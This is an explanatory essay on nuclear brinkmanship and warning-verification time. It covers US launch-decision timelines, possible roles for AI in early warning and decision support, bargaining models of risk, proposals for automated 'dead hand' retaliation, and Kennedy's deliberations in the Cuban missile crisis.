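# Brinkmanship, AI and the time to verify a warning in a nuclear crisis

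## How a warning becomes a launch decision, and where AI enters

Brinkmanship means coercing an opponent by raising a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls. Between nuclear-armed states, that disaster is nuclear war, which could start by mistake if a leader receives warning of an attack, has minutes to judge whether it is real, and orders a strike that the evidence does not justify. Armed forces rely on computers to turn sensor data into warnings, and artificial intelligence (AI) could take on more of the work, from spotting a missile to drafting the options a leader chooses from. Analysts disagree about whether this will give leaders more or less time to check a warning.

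A country's nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, sensors, computers and links that bring warnings to leaders and orders to forces. The US version has perhaps 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for members of Congress. More is publicly known about the US version than about any other, and most published estimates of decision time concern it.

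### From detection to launch

Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces this "sole authority" to a 1948 National Security Council policy, which later policy documents have kept. The president need not consult anyone, and neither Congress nor the generals can overrule the order. Officers may question an order's legality, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024), this is more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

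The political scientist Peter Feaver, whom Knight-Boyle quotes, separates scenarios in which the military wakes up the president from those in which the president wakes up the military. Incoming missiles set the deadline only in the first case. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) reconstructs a timeline of that case for a Russian attack. The timeline is Bruce Blair's own estimate, not an official one, and Blair was a former missile launch officer who became a persistent critic of the system.

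| Minutes after Russian launch | Step in Blair's reconstruction |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the missile's hot exhaust and send the data to warning centres |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in a threat to North America |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and dial in the advisers they can reach |
| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, briefs the president on the threat and the options |
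| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; warning teams confirm the attack and update the likely targets |
| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates |
| 17 to 17.5 | The president names an option and proves his or her identity with a code |
| 18 to 20 | The Pentagon's war room sends the launch order |
| 20 to 22 | Crews authenticate the order, then target and unlock their missiles |
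| 22 to 27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to explode on US territory |

The work in the first few minutes is harder than the table suggests. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a declassified 2011 Strategic Command instruction, which newer rules may have replaced. The instruction divides warning into three tasks. Detection distinguishes a launch from background noise such as aurora or solar glare. Discrimination uses the missile's bearing and location to determine whether it threatens US interests, and notification passes the result to command centres. Operators can adjust how many spurious reports each task produces, but according to the instruction, the "anomalous report potential can never be eliminated".

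How far they adjust it depends on how much harm a mistake would do. For short-range missiles heading for troops overseas, the same instruction puts speed first and allows more false reports, since taking cover unnecessarily does a soldier little harm. For an attack on North America, it requires warning to be unambiguous. The military has therefore already made opposite choices between speed and accuracy for the two problems, even though both kinds of warning use some of the same satellites.

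The main safeguard against a false strategic warning is a second kind of sensor. Officials call this dual phenomenology, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) defines as drawing on "two independent information sources using different physical principles", such as infrared satellites and radar. Sunlight that triggers a false alarm on an infrared sensor is unlikely to produce a matching radar track. But this check takes time, because radars can't detect a missile until it comes into view. Knight-Boyle estimates that this happens roughly ten minutes after launch for the main network of five sites, depending on where the missile started. In Blair's timeline, the president is already on the line by then. Knight-Boyle explicitly raises the possibility that a president who felt pressed could order a launch before any radar data arrived.

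Warnings do not normally go straight to the president. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that staff first try to confirm what is happening, then bring in more senior people, and add the president if necessary. A massive surprise attack would cut most of this process short. If the discussion turns to nuclear options, a formal decision conference replaces the emergency conference. Blair notes that advisers sometimes fail to join in time and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views.

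The options are prepared in advance. A military aide who stays near the president carries them in a briefcase called the "football", and the president carries the identifying codes on a card called the "biscuit". Planners simplified the list of options after Jimmy Carter complained that it was too dense for a quick decision. The launch order is about half the length of a tweet, according to Blair, and nobody can call it back once it has gone out.

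*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study required by Congress, describes the decision process as a loop rather than a conveyor belt. Advisers move back and forth between assessing the situation and weighing responses, and a nuclear order is one possible outcome, not the default. This is a fair correction for a crisis lasting days, but in the case Blair describes there would be time for perhaps one pass through the loop.

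### How much time remains

A land-based missile from Russia needs around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and a missile from a submarine closer to shore might need half that, according to the Congressional Research Service. Decision time is what remains of the flight for the leader after detection, assessment and the carrying out of an order have taken their share. An illustrative calculation, with 8 minutes for detection and assessment and 7 to transmit and execute the order, runs as follows:

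Land-based missile: 30 − 8 − 7 = 15 minutes

Submarine missile: 15 − 8 − 7 = 0 minutes

Published estimates of how long the president would have to deliberate during the longer flight are shorter than 15 minutes. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who put it at less than 10. In Blair's timeline, deliberation starts after ten minutes, and the last land-based missile leaves ten minutes after the decision. Because that missile has to be gone by minute 27, seven minutes remain for deliberation. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, give 18 to 28 minutes, but this covers both warning and deliberation. They subtract only the launch procedure, which takes two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarines.

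These estimates differ partly because each author counts different things as deliberation. All of them are reconstructions, since no president has gone through the sequence during a real nuclear attack, and Chambers and colleagues say only that there would be "a limited number of minutes". The submarine case leaves less time on any of these estimates. Blair thinks stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines off the coast would probably escape detection for their whole flight, leaving no warning to check.

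Resolution time is the time it takes to establish whether an alarm is real or false. If it is longer than the decision time, the leader must either act on an unresolved alarm or let the deadline pass.

### Why there is a deadline at all

A president can always let the deadline pass. It matters only if the president wants to launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons on sensor evidence of an attack, before any warhead has exploded. "Launch under attack" is a common name for much the same option. *Loose Cannons* (Blair, 2020) lists the requirements for launch on warning as early detection, a quick presidential decision and rapid launch by the commanders of the forces.

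The pressure to fire at once comes mostly from missiles in silos. Bombers can take off and submarines on patrol are very hard to find, but silos cannot move, and a missile still in its silo when a warhead arrives will probably be destroyed. Chambers and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems. If an attack threatened only a few silos, hundreds of other missiles would remain, along with the submarines, as a second-strike force able to survive the attack and retaliate. They think only a massive attack that looked likely to succeed would create strong pressure to fire at once, and they consider such an attack extremely unlikely. Successive administrations have kept the option of firing before warheads arrive, but their policy has been not to rely on it.

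A second source of pressure is that a president may fear the attack will destroy the command system, or kill the president, before any order can go out. Survivable submarines do not remove this pressure, because in that case nobody would be able to direct them.

Experts and officials have long disagreed about whether to keep launch on warning at all. The National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents, records criticism from inside and outside the government, and notes that the Minuteman land-based missiles kept the same alert status after the Cold War ended. Critics say that a leader without the option would have to wait, and would find out in that time whether the alarm was false. Defenders reply that a president can already choose to wait, and that an enemy who cannot count on destroying the missiles in their silos has less reason to attack. Chambers and colleagues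 side with the defenders and recommend keeping the ability to launch promptly. Both sides accept, though, that the time available for a decision depends partly on policy. A president prepared to lose the silos has hours to decide instead of the minutes calculated above.

Russia, like the United States, has warning satellites and radars, and its published doctrine lists reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against it among the grounds for nuclear use. Its president, defence minister and chief of the general staff reportedly each have a nuclear briefcase. China pledges never to use nuclear weapons first and has historically kept most warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime, which rules out a launch within minutes. The US Defense Department believes that China is now building the sensors and silo forces for launch on warning. If so, China's leaders will face the same deadline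 for deciding whether to launch.

### The fast clock and the slow clock

All of this concerns the minutes after a sensor reports a launch, but a political crisis unfolds more slowly. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, contrasts the minutes of launch on warning with crises in which leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate. Chambers and colleagues similarly distinguish windows of minutes from windows of "hours or a few days". They think a US president would most likely face a nuclear decision in the longer window, after an adversary has used a nuclear weapon in a regional war and Washington must decide how to respond.

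On the fast clock, a leader needs to know whether there are missiles and where they are going, and more sensor data can settle that. The question on the slow clock is usually what the opponent intends, which radar can do little to answer. For that, a leader needs intelligence, advice from allies and, if possible, a conversation with the opponent. There is time for all of these, though delay carries risks if the opponent is consolidating a position or preparing another strike.

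Events on the slow clock also affect the fast one. Chambers and colleagues explain that analysts consider the international situation when they assess a warning, and treat a sudden alarm on a quiet day with suspicion. In a severe crisis, the same reasoning gives them less reason to doubt an alarm, because an attack is more plausible and a faulty sensor reading fits what everyone fears.

"Verification" also has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Warning verification is checking that a reported attack is real before acting on it, and it belongs to the fast clock. Compliance verification is checking that another state keeps a promise, such as limiting its warheads or keeping humans in charge of launch, and it can take months or years. Analysts propose AI for both, but software that is excellent at distinguishing a missile from a sensor fault would not help determine whether a rival had automated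 its launch procedures.

### Where AI can enter

The earliest point at which AI can enter is detection. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Other programs could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with a library of known signatures, or look for patterns in the readings that point to a failing sensor.

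The next step is data fusion, which merges satellite, radar and intelligence reports into one picture. Participants in a workshop of 30 specialists, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), said that the United States already uses older, rule-based AI to combine data for early warning. Shanahan, a retired general, wrote the same year that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications systems. The two statements conflict less if Shanahan meant modern AI that learns from data, and the workshop participants were unsure how far the military had gone with such systems. Scharre and Depp report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that nuclear uses of AI are for now "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning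 and intelligence work.

Using AI for assessment is a larger step. The software would estimate whether the merged picture amounts to an attack and what the opponent intends, and Agahi doubts that it would grasp the political and military context needed to judge this. In option drafting, the last stage before the decision, a decision-support system proposes responses and forecasts their effects, and a human chooses. The workshop participants considered planning, targeting and decision support among the riskier uses, because good data are scarce and a person under time pressure cannot easily check the output. They worried much less about maintenance and logistics.

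AI can also influence a launch decision from outside NC3. Shanahan's main concern is AI in ordinary intelligence and conventional military systems, whose conclusions may reach a president's briefing without anyone there knowing that AI shaped them. A ban on AI within NC3 would not cover these systems.

AI might give the president more time to decide by speeding up detection and assessment. Suppose, again for illustration, that software halves the 8 minutes these steps take. The president would then have 19 minutes instead of 15, or four instead of zero in the submarine case. Chambers and colleagues caution that flight time sets the limit in a large attack, and that even perfect detection would add only "seconds or minutes". They would rather see investment in reducing false alarms. By that reasoning, AI would be more useful on the fast clock if it shortened the resolution time, so that a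 radar fault or stray satellite reading was explained before the president had to choose. On the slow clock, AI might detect signs of an opponent's preparations days earlier, though Chambers and colleagues warn that a system built to find such signs may overinterpret them.

Some of the workshop participants feared the opposite, that rapid machine analysis would encourage rapid decisions and speed up the whole conflict. The four minutes saved in the example would then only make the order come earlier. Speed is part of the official aim. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said that it would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop, meaning that the machine cannot act until a person approves. Automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output over other evidence that contradicts it, could shorten deliberation further,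 because an assessment given with high confidence seems to leave less to discuss.

An opponent's AI could have the same effect. Shanahan points to systems that might one day reliably track missile submarines and mobile launchers. A state that lost confidence that its second-strike force would survive would have more reason to fire early. Waiting out a doubtful warning, which carries little risk while the submarines are safe, would become dangerous.

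Neither expectation had been tested in a serious comparison by the time of the workshop. Participants pointed out that governments can create decision time without AI by changing doctrine or organisation. A mandatory waiting period before an order takes effect would be one such change. Participants also pointed out that the United States had no agreed method for judging whether software would create that time better or more safely.

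## The theory of brinkmanship and what speed does to it

A waiting period before a launch order takes effect would make nuclear war by mistake less likely. It would also weaken any threat that relies on the risk of such a mistake, and the theory of nuclear bargaining is largely about threats of that kind.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

If two states can each destroy the other even after absorbing an attack, neither can credibly threaten to start a nuclear war. Carrying out the threat would be suicide, and an opponent who knows this can ignore it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) proposed a way around this problem, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". A state that would never choose nuclear war can still take steps that might cause one, and its opponent has to take that risk into account.

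Schelling pictured two mountaineers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can threaten to push the other off, because both would die. But one can step closer to the edge, or dance on loose gravel, until the other gives in. Schelling's favorite real-life example was a fighter pilot who "buzzes" another aircraft, flying so close that the two might collide although nobody wants them to. Leaders can raise the same sort of risk by putting more forces on alert, moving them nearer the opponent or giving junior commanders more authority to fire.

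Scholars disagree about how well brinkmanship works. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reviews the dispute. Matthew Kroenig argues that nuclear threats can succeed and that a superior arsenal helps. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann find little evidence that such threats achieve anything beyond self-defence, and have called brinkmanship a myth.

### How much risk a side will accept

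The political scientist Robert Powell treated a crisis as a contest over who will accept more risk. In Powell's models, a state either yields or stays in, and staying in raises the chance that events will get out of control. Neither side knows for certain how much risk the other will accept. The contest ends when one side yields or disaster happens.

A simplified version shows how much risk a side should accept for one more step. Let W be the gain from winning, L the loss from yielding, D the loss from disaster, and q the chance that the opponent yields next. Suppose that the side taking the step plans to give way itself if the opponent is still holding firm afterwards. If no disaster occurs, its average result is:

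A = qW − (1 − q)L

Call the risk of disaster in this step r. Standing firm is worth (1 − r)A − rD, while yielding at once is worth −L. Standing firm is therefore better when:

(1 − r)A − rD > −L

Because A + L equals q(W + L), this rearranges to:

r < q(W + L) / (D + A)

With W = L = 10, D = 1000 and q = 0.5, A is zero and the limit is 1%. These values are only illustrative. The table shows how changing one of them affects the limit.

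| Change to the example | Highest risk worth accepting for one step |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Yielding costs 100 instead of 10 | 5.8% |
| The opponent will probably yield (q = 0.9) | 1.8% |
| The opponent will probably hold firm (q = 0.1) | 0.2% |

A leader who dreads backing down will accept almost six times as much risk as in the original example. This willingness to accept risk is roughly what theorists mean by resolve. The opponent can only infer it from the risks the leader takes, so each side has a reason to take risks to appear more resolved.

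Ten steps at 1% each carry a 9.6% chance of disaster (1 − 0.99¹⁰), a risk the same leader would refuse to take all at once. If the opponent had an even chance of yielding at each step, fewer than one contest in a thousand would still be unresolved after ten steps. Long contests are more likely when leaders overestimate q, the opponent's chance of yielding at each step. If the true chance is one in ten, about a third of contests will last through all ten steps with neither a winner nor a disaster.

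### What speed changes

Faster decisions affect this calculation in three ways. First, they fit more steps into each hour of the crisis. This raises the total danger when the way out takes a fixed amount of time, as some do because envoys have to travel and governments have to meet. Suppose a mediator needs two days and each step carries a 1% risk of disaster. The chance of disaster before the mediation succeeds is 2% at one step a day and 38% at one step an hour. Speed makes no difference to the total danger if the contest ends after a certain number of steps, however long they take.

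Speed also has some offsetting benefit. Part of the risk in a crisis comes from having forces on alert, whatever the leaders do, and a shorter crisis exposes both sides to less of it. Whether a quick crisis is safer than a slow one therefore depends on how much of the risk comes from the leaders' moves and how much from the time forces spend on alert.

Speed also gives a leader less time between steps to watch the opponent and correct their guess at q. In the example, a leader who learns that the opponent will almost certainly hold firm should accept a risk of no more than 0.2%. If that news is in an intelligence report the leader hasn't read, they may take another 1% step and run five times the risk that the evidence justifies. A leader may also miss a sign that the opponent is ready to settle, and take another step needlessly. Schelling wrote of leaving the opponent the "last clear chance"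 to avoid disaster, which only works if the opponent has time to notice the chance and take it.

Finally, speed affects how many accidents officers can stop. Suppose that 2% of steps cause an accident that could lead to war, and that officers stop half of these in time, which gives the 1% risk used above. If they are too rushed to stop any, the risk per step doubles to 2%, and the chance of disaster over ten steps is 18%. If they have time to stop nine in ten, the chance over ten steps falls to 2%.

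A leader who knew that haste had doubled the risk to 2% ought to back down, because that is above the limit. In the model, speed that both sides can see may therefore make them more careful. Speed does more harm when leaders underestimate it, for instance because they don't know how quickly the opponent's forces will react to a move.

### The fear of being struck first

The discussion so far has assumed that neither side gains by starting the war, but Schelling also considered cases where striking first is better than being struck. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, and the burglar would be happy to leave. But each may fire because the other seems about to, or because he fears that the other expects him to fire. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

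The same kind of arithmetic applies. Let F be the cost of a war that a state starts itself, S the cost of a war in which the enemy strikes first, and p the chance that the enemy is about to strike. If waiting costs nothing when no attack is coming, striking first is better only when:

p > F / S

If the enemy can retaliate almost as heavily after being hit, F might be 950 and S 1000, and a leader would have to be more than 95% sure of an attack to strike first. If a first strike could destroy most of the enemy's weapons, F might be only 400, and the leader would have to be only more than 40% sure. Weapons that arrive quickly can lower this threshold by making a surprise attack more effective. They also leave less time to estimate p accurately. And p can rise on both sides even if neither is preparing an attack, since each government knows that the other is making the same calculation and may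 be growing more frightened.

A false alarm would be especially dangerous here, because it raises p directly. The main protection is forces that can survive an attack, and Schelling pointed out that considering surprise attack can therefore reverse the usual answer on whether to limit missile numbers. Suppose a state needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the state owns 200 missiles, the attacker needs about 200 to reduce them to 100. If it owns 400, the attacker needs about 800, because it has to fire at each missile twice. A treaty that capped both sides at a low number could therefore make a first strike easier.

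### Who or what supplies the chance

Pauly and McDermott argue in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023) that this theory has never explained where the "chance" comes from. Schelling listed several possible sources, including accidents, third parties and imperfect machinery, and said the uncertainty had to come from outside the threatener's control. But an accident does not by itself start a nuclear war. Someone still has to decide how to respond, and if that person is as rational as the theory assumes, the response will stop short of mutual destruction. The opponent would then have little reason to be afraid.

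Powell noticed a version of this difficulty and wrote that the threat depends on "a particular irrational act". He thought such an act implausible when leaders stayed in control. Pauly and McDermott think it quite plausible, because people under stress do irrational things. They also object that Powell's formal model treats the risk as growing on its own while a crisis lasts, although leaders often create it on purpose.

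They identify three sources of chance. The first is accidents, after which leaders still have a choice. The second is a leader's self-control, which may fail through panic, rage or a misreading of the enemy. The third is control over others, since a subordinate may act without permission and the enemy may react unexpectedly to a limited attack. In their revised picture, the cliff has ledges. A climber who slips will probably land on one and must then decide whether to climb back up or go further down.

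If war followed automatically from an accident, extra decision time would help very little. If leaders can still stop at several points on the way to war, it matters how much time they have at each one. Pauly and McDermott expect short deadlines to favour fast, intuitive thinking, which depends heavily on emotion. They describe two biases that could make this worse. People at the top of a hierarchy tend to overestimate their control over events and to see an opponent as more unified than it is. They can therefore mistake the actions of a lost pilot or a disobedient commander for something the enemy's capital ordered. McDermott (2026) adds that AI and hypersonic missiles may increase both time pressure and misperception.

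Haste need not produce aggression, however. The research that Pauly and McDermott cite finds that anger makes people more willing to take risks and more confident of winning, whereas fear makes them more cautious. A hurried and frightened leader might freeze or give way. Pauly and McDermott think that the selection of leaders favours overconfident and narcissistic people, which would make aggression more likely. But no two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war, so most of their historical cases come from conventional wars, some of them ancient. They explain convincingly how haste could lead to escalation, but they do not show how often it would.

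Pretending to be reckless can fail. In 1969 Richard Nixon tried to persuade North Vietnam that he was out of control, and 18 nuclear-armed bombers flew toward Soviet airspace as part of the act. A senior Vietnamese official later said that his government saw through it because American troops were already withdrawing. Even a convincing act might not have worked, because there is no point in giving in to an opponent who seems beyond reason and may attack anyway. This kind of threat has to combine a risk of disaster with a believable promise that the risk will end if the target complies.

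On this account, more time helps only if the leader uses it well. In *The new psychology of nuclear brinkmanship* (2023), an episode of Brown University's podcast Trending Globally, Pauly said that Schelling had described crises as a "problem of haste". Arms control can ease that problem, for example by banning the low, fast trajectories that let submarine-launched missiles arrive sooner. But Pauly also wanted a procedure that would make leaders think carefully during the extra minutes. McDermott suggested that the president should need the agreement of other senior officials.

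### Tying one's hands with a machine

Pauly and McDermott make an exception for a doomsday machine, which would carry out a threat without further human choice. Building one would be an extreme case of what bargaining theorists call tying one's hands. In the game of chicken, two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other must swerve to avoid a crash.

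Schwartz and Horowitz apply this reasoning to nuclear launch. A computer does not fear retaliation unless it is programmed to, so a leader who hands it the launch decision can make a threat that would sound like a bluff if a human had to carry it out. Their survey experiments with British politicians and members of the public gave this idea some support, though the results were inconsistent.

The closest historical example is the Soviet system Perimeter, known informally as the Dead Hand. Blair (1993) brought it to public attention and reported that US intelligence had tracked a test on 13 November 1984 that seemed unremarkable at the time. The Soviets fired two missiles 40 minutes apart. According to The Independent, one was a communications rocket and the other was an SS-18, a heavy long-range missile, which was launched by remote control. Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985, according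 to West Hawaii Today (2012).

As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, the system did nothing until someone turned it on. It then monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs that a nuclear weapon had exploded on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, authority to launch passed to an officer in a protected bunker. Special rockets would then fly over the surviving missiles and transmit the order to fire.

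Accounts differ on how automatic this was. Blair wrote in 1993 that thousands of warheads could launch automatically once the top commanders were dead. Most later descriptions include officers in the bunker. A blog post on Daily Kos (2009) reports that the Soviets planned a version without the officers and abandoned it as too risky.

The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, which made it useless for brinkmanship, since nobody can give in to a threat they haven't heard of. Two people who knew the system told the journalist Nicholas Thompson that its purpose was instead to stop Soviet leaders from firing too early, according to a 2009 *Wired* article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. One of them, Valery Yarynich, was a colonel who had helped to develop it. According to The Citizen's *Dead Hand’s nuclear revenge*, he regarded it as insurance against hasty decisions on unverified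 information. A leader who received a doubtful warning could switch on Perimeter and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if everyone in the Kremlin died.

Automation of this sort would give leaders more time to decide, because they would no longer fear that an attack would kill them before any order went out. Much of the evidence comes from interviews with people who worked on the system and may have wanted to present it favourably. Still, the explanation fits the design, which required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before anyone could fire, so a false radar track would not have been enough.

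### The case for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, proposed an automated system for the United States. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were shrinking the time for a decision, and that a president might have six minutes at most. They considered three other remedies:

- The United States could build forces better able to ride out a first strike, such as missiles on road or rail launchers.
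- It could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike.
- It could put its own missiles close to Russia and China, so that their leaders faced the same time pressure and had a reason to negotiate.

They saw serious drawbacks in each of these. In their fourth option, the president would choose responses in advance, and AI would detect an attack, select the matching response and direct the forces. They conceded that AI was "no panacea".

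*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) describes the proposal in more detail. In peacetime, a new president would review a range of attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the software would speed up the processing of warnings and show the president the closest choice made earlier. In a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and make the system a bargaining tool by telling the adversary that any strike would bring an automatic response.

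Part of this proposal answers Pauly and McDermott's worry, since a president who has thought about the options calmly is less likely to choose one in a rage. But that benefit comes from the peacetime exercise and would also be available in manual mode. Automatic mode adds the ability to launch without a further decision. Unlike Perimeter, it would respond to weapons that its sensors reported in flight, before any had exploded.

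Lowther and McGiffin would guard against errors by requiring several algorithms of different design to produce the same result, with people stepping in if they did not. This would catch a flaw in one program but do less about bad data, because several programs reading the same infrared signal could all misclassify sunlight as a launch. The existing check against radar protects better against that kind of error.

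*Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) disputes the claim that new weapons have transformed the problem. On a long flight, a hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it gives leaders more warning, although they cannot predict where it will land. Russia's nuclear torpedo could threaten ports but not Strategic Command, which is inland in Nebraska. Cruise missiles from submarines near the coast are a real danger to Washington, but in O'Brien's view they have been for decades. These are good objections, but they don't remove the danger from submarines, which may leave the president no time at all.

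O'Brien also argued that a computer might have to work with false or missing information in a crisis. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a computer champion at the board game Go, in which both players can see every piece. In a crisis, an enemy has a strong incentive to feed false data to the other side's sensors, and fighting may destroy the sensors and communication links the software relies on. People would struggle with this too, but O'Brien saw no reason to expect a computer to do better. Cheaper ways to keep control of the forces included mobile command posts, letters of instruction aboard submarines, and a presidential aircraft that could refuel in the air to stay up longer. All of them reduce the pressure to decide at once, as Perimeter supposedly did, without giving software the power to launch.

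Automation is also difficult to use as a bargaining tactic. The adversary may keep pushing if it expects the president to switch the system off. If the president can't switch it off, nobody can correct a mistake, and an adversary that gives in has no assurance that the danger will pass. In both cases, the adversary has to take it largely on trust that the software exists and is set up as claimed.

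Hand-tying also adds the least credibility where Lowther and McGiffin want to use it, because an adversary already has good reason to believe that the United States would retaliate for a nuclear attack on its own territory. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, are more concerned about threats that would otherwise be hard to believe. A state might invade a neighbour and announce that its automated system would fire if anyone came to the neighbour's defence. Schwartz and Horowitz think governments may be tempted to try this, and warn against it.

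### Why a state might refuse delay

Suppose a state adopts a confirmation window, a fixed minimum period in which people must check and reaffirm a decision before it takes effect. In the earlier example, officers stopped half of all dangerous accidents, and each step carried a 1% risk. If the window lets them stop nine in ten, the risk per step falls to 0.2%. An opponent who will accept a risk of up to 0.8% would have yielded before but can now stand firm. To restore the pressure, the state would have to take steps five times as likely to cause an accident, which would cancel the safety the window had provided.

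A government that expects to win contests of nerve therefore has a reason to reject such a window, or to agree to one in peacetime and suspend it in a crisis. A government that expects to lose them would want both sides to have one. Even a state with no interest in brinkmanship may hesitate, because an enemy that knew about the window could try to destroy its missiles before the window closed. Forces that can survive an attack would ease that fear, but a government that expects to win would still object, because its bargaining power depends on the opponent believing that an accident could escalate out of control.

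## What past nuclear crises show about time and restraint

People who favour delay usually point to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. After learning that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba, John F. Kennedy had almost a week to choose a response, and he chose a milder one than he had first intended. He secretly recorded many of his meetings on the crisis, so historians can follow the change almost day by day. For later crises, they rely much more on memoirs and partly declassified files.

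### Cuba: the first day

McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told Kennedy about the spy-plane photographs at 8:45 a.m. on Tuesday 16 October. The advisers met three hours later. Near the end of that meeting Kennedy said "we're going to take out these, uh, missiles", according to the transcript in the JFK Library's *President Kennedy's appointments, October 16, 1962* (1996). He had not yet decided whether to bomb airfields and other targets too, or whether to invade. Bundy had to ask if Kennedy had definitely decided against a political approach.

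The case for speed rested on how soon the missiles would be ready. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, wanted everyone to agree that any air strike had to come before then, because afterwards the Soviets might fire some missiles before they were hit. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, thought a sudden strike might be safer. He reasoned that Moscow could let the matter drop if Washington announced that it planned nothing further, whereas a slow public build-up would commit the Soviets to retaliate. At a separate meeting of the military chiefs that morning, an air force general warned that delay "could touch off nuclear war", according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 16*. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, did most to keep a slower course under discussion, in which the United States would first warn its allies and the Soviet leader Nikita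 Khrushchev.

More doubts had surfaced by the evening, according to the JFK Library's *Off the Record Meeting on Cuba* (1996). McNamara described a middle course of open surveillance and a blockade against further weapons. He also complained that nobody had thought through the consequences of an attack, and asked how the United States would stop after the first fifty or hundred bombing sorties. Kennedy said the Soviet move was like putting American medium-range missiles in Turkey, which would be "goddam dangerous". An adviser, probably Bundy, told him that the United States had done exactly that, and those missiles became part of the settlement eleven days later.

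The air force was not ready to launch a well-prepared attack immediately. McNamara said in the morning that it could strike within hours if absolutely necessary, but by the evening he gave Saturday as the earliest date. New photographs would arrive on Wednesday night, technicians would process and interpret them on Thursday, and staff would turn them into target folders on Friday. Kennedy therefore did not have to decide until 24 hours before the strike. Nobody had designed this delay as a safeguard, and modern software that picks targets from images in minutes would largely remove it.

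### From an air strike to a blockade

By Thursday 18 October, Kennedy and many of his advisers were leaning towards a blockade. His brother Robert, the attorney general, was not yet convinced. A History News Network article quotes him asking that day, "Has a blockade ever brought anybody down?"

*The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) transcribes Kennedy's Friday meeting with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. Analysts now judged that two of the missile sites were operational and could launch missiles within 18 hours of a decision to fire. The chiefs still wanted a surprise air strike. General Curtis LeMay of the air force said a blockade would "lead right into war" and compared it to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Admiral George Anderson objected that a blockade would give the Soviets time to assemble the missiles and bombers already on the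 island.

Kennedy answered that if he bombed Cuba, the Soviets would probably seize West Berlin, which his forces there could not defend, and he would have no response left except nuclear weapons. He did not think a blockade was safe either, since the Soviets might blockade Berlin in return.

LeMay also warned that the Soviets would hide their mobile missiles in the woods as soon as they knew the Americans had seen them. This was a strong argument for acting quickly, but it was wrong. Naftali and Zelikow note that the missiles and their equipment were far too large to move into dense woodland, but American officials took several more days to realise it. A decision on the first day would have relied on the mistaken belief that the missiles could be hidden there.

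Over the weekend the blockade gained support, partly because it did not rule out a later attack. McNamara told the National Security Council on Saturday that the United States would have to offer something in return for the removal of the missiles from Cuba, according to JFK: The Last Speech's *Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026). He suggested withdrawing the American missiles from Turkey and Italy, and possibly accepting a time limit on the use of the American base at Guantanamo. He rejected an ultimatum backed by an air strike as too risky. Kennedy announced the blockade, which he called a quarantine, on the evening of Monday 22 October.

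### Would a faster decision have been an attack?

In The American Presidency Project's *Television and Radio Interview* (1962), recorded that December, Kennedy said that he would probably not have chosen as prudently in the Cuban missile crisis if he had been forced to act in the first 24 hours. About 15 people had worked on the decision for five or six days, he said, and they had often changed their minds. *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962* quotes his speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, who recalled that a "surgical" strike appealed "to almost everyone" at first, including Kennedy on Tuesday and Wednesday.

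Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days* (Kennedy, 1969), also describes a general feeling that an air strike "could be the only course". The memoir is unreliable in other respects, and an essay on History News Network argues that the tapes have destroyed its credibility as history, but the recordings of the first day support this part of his account.

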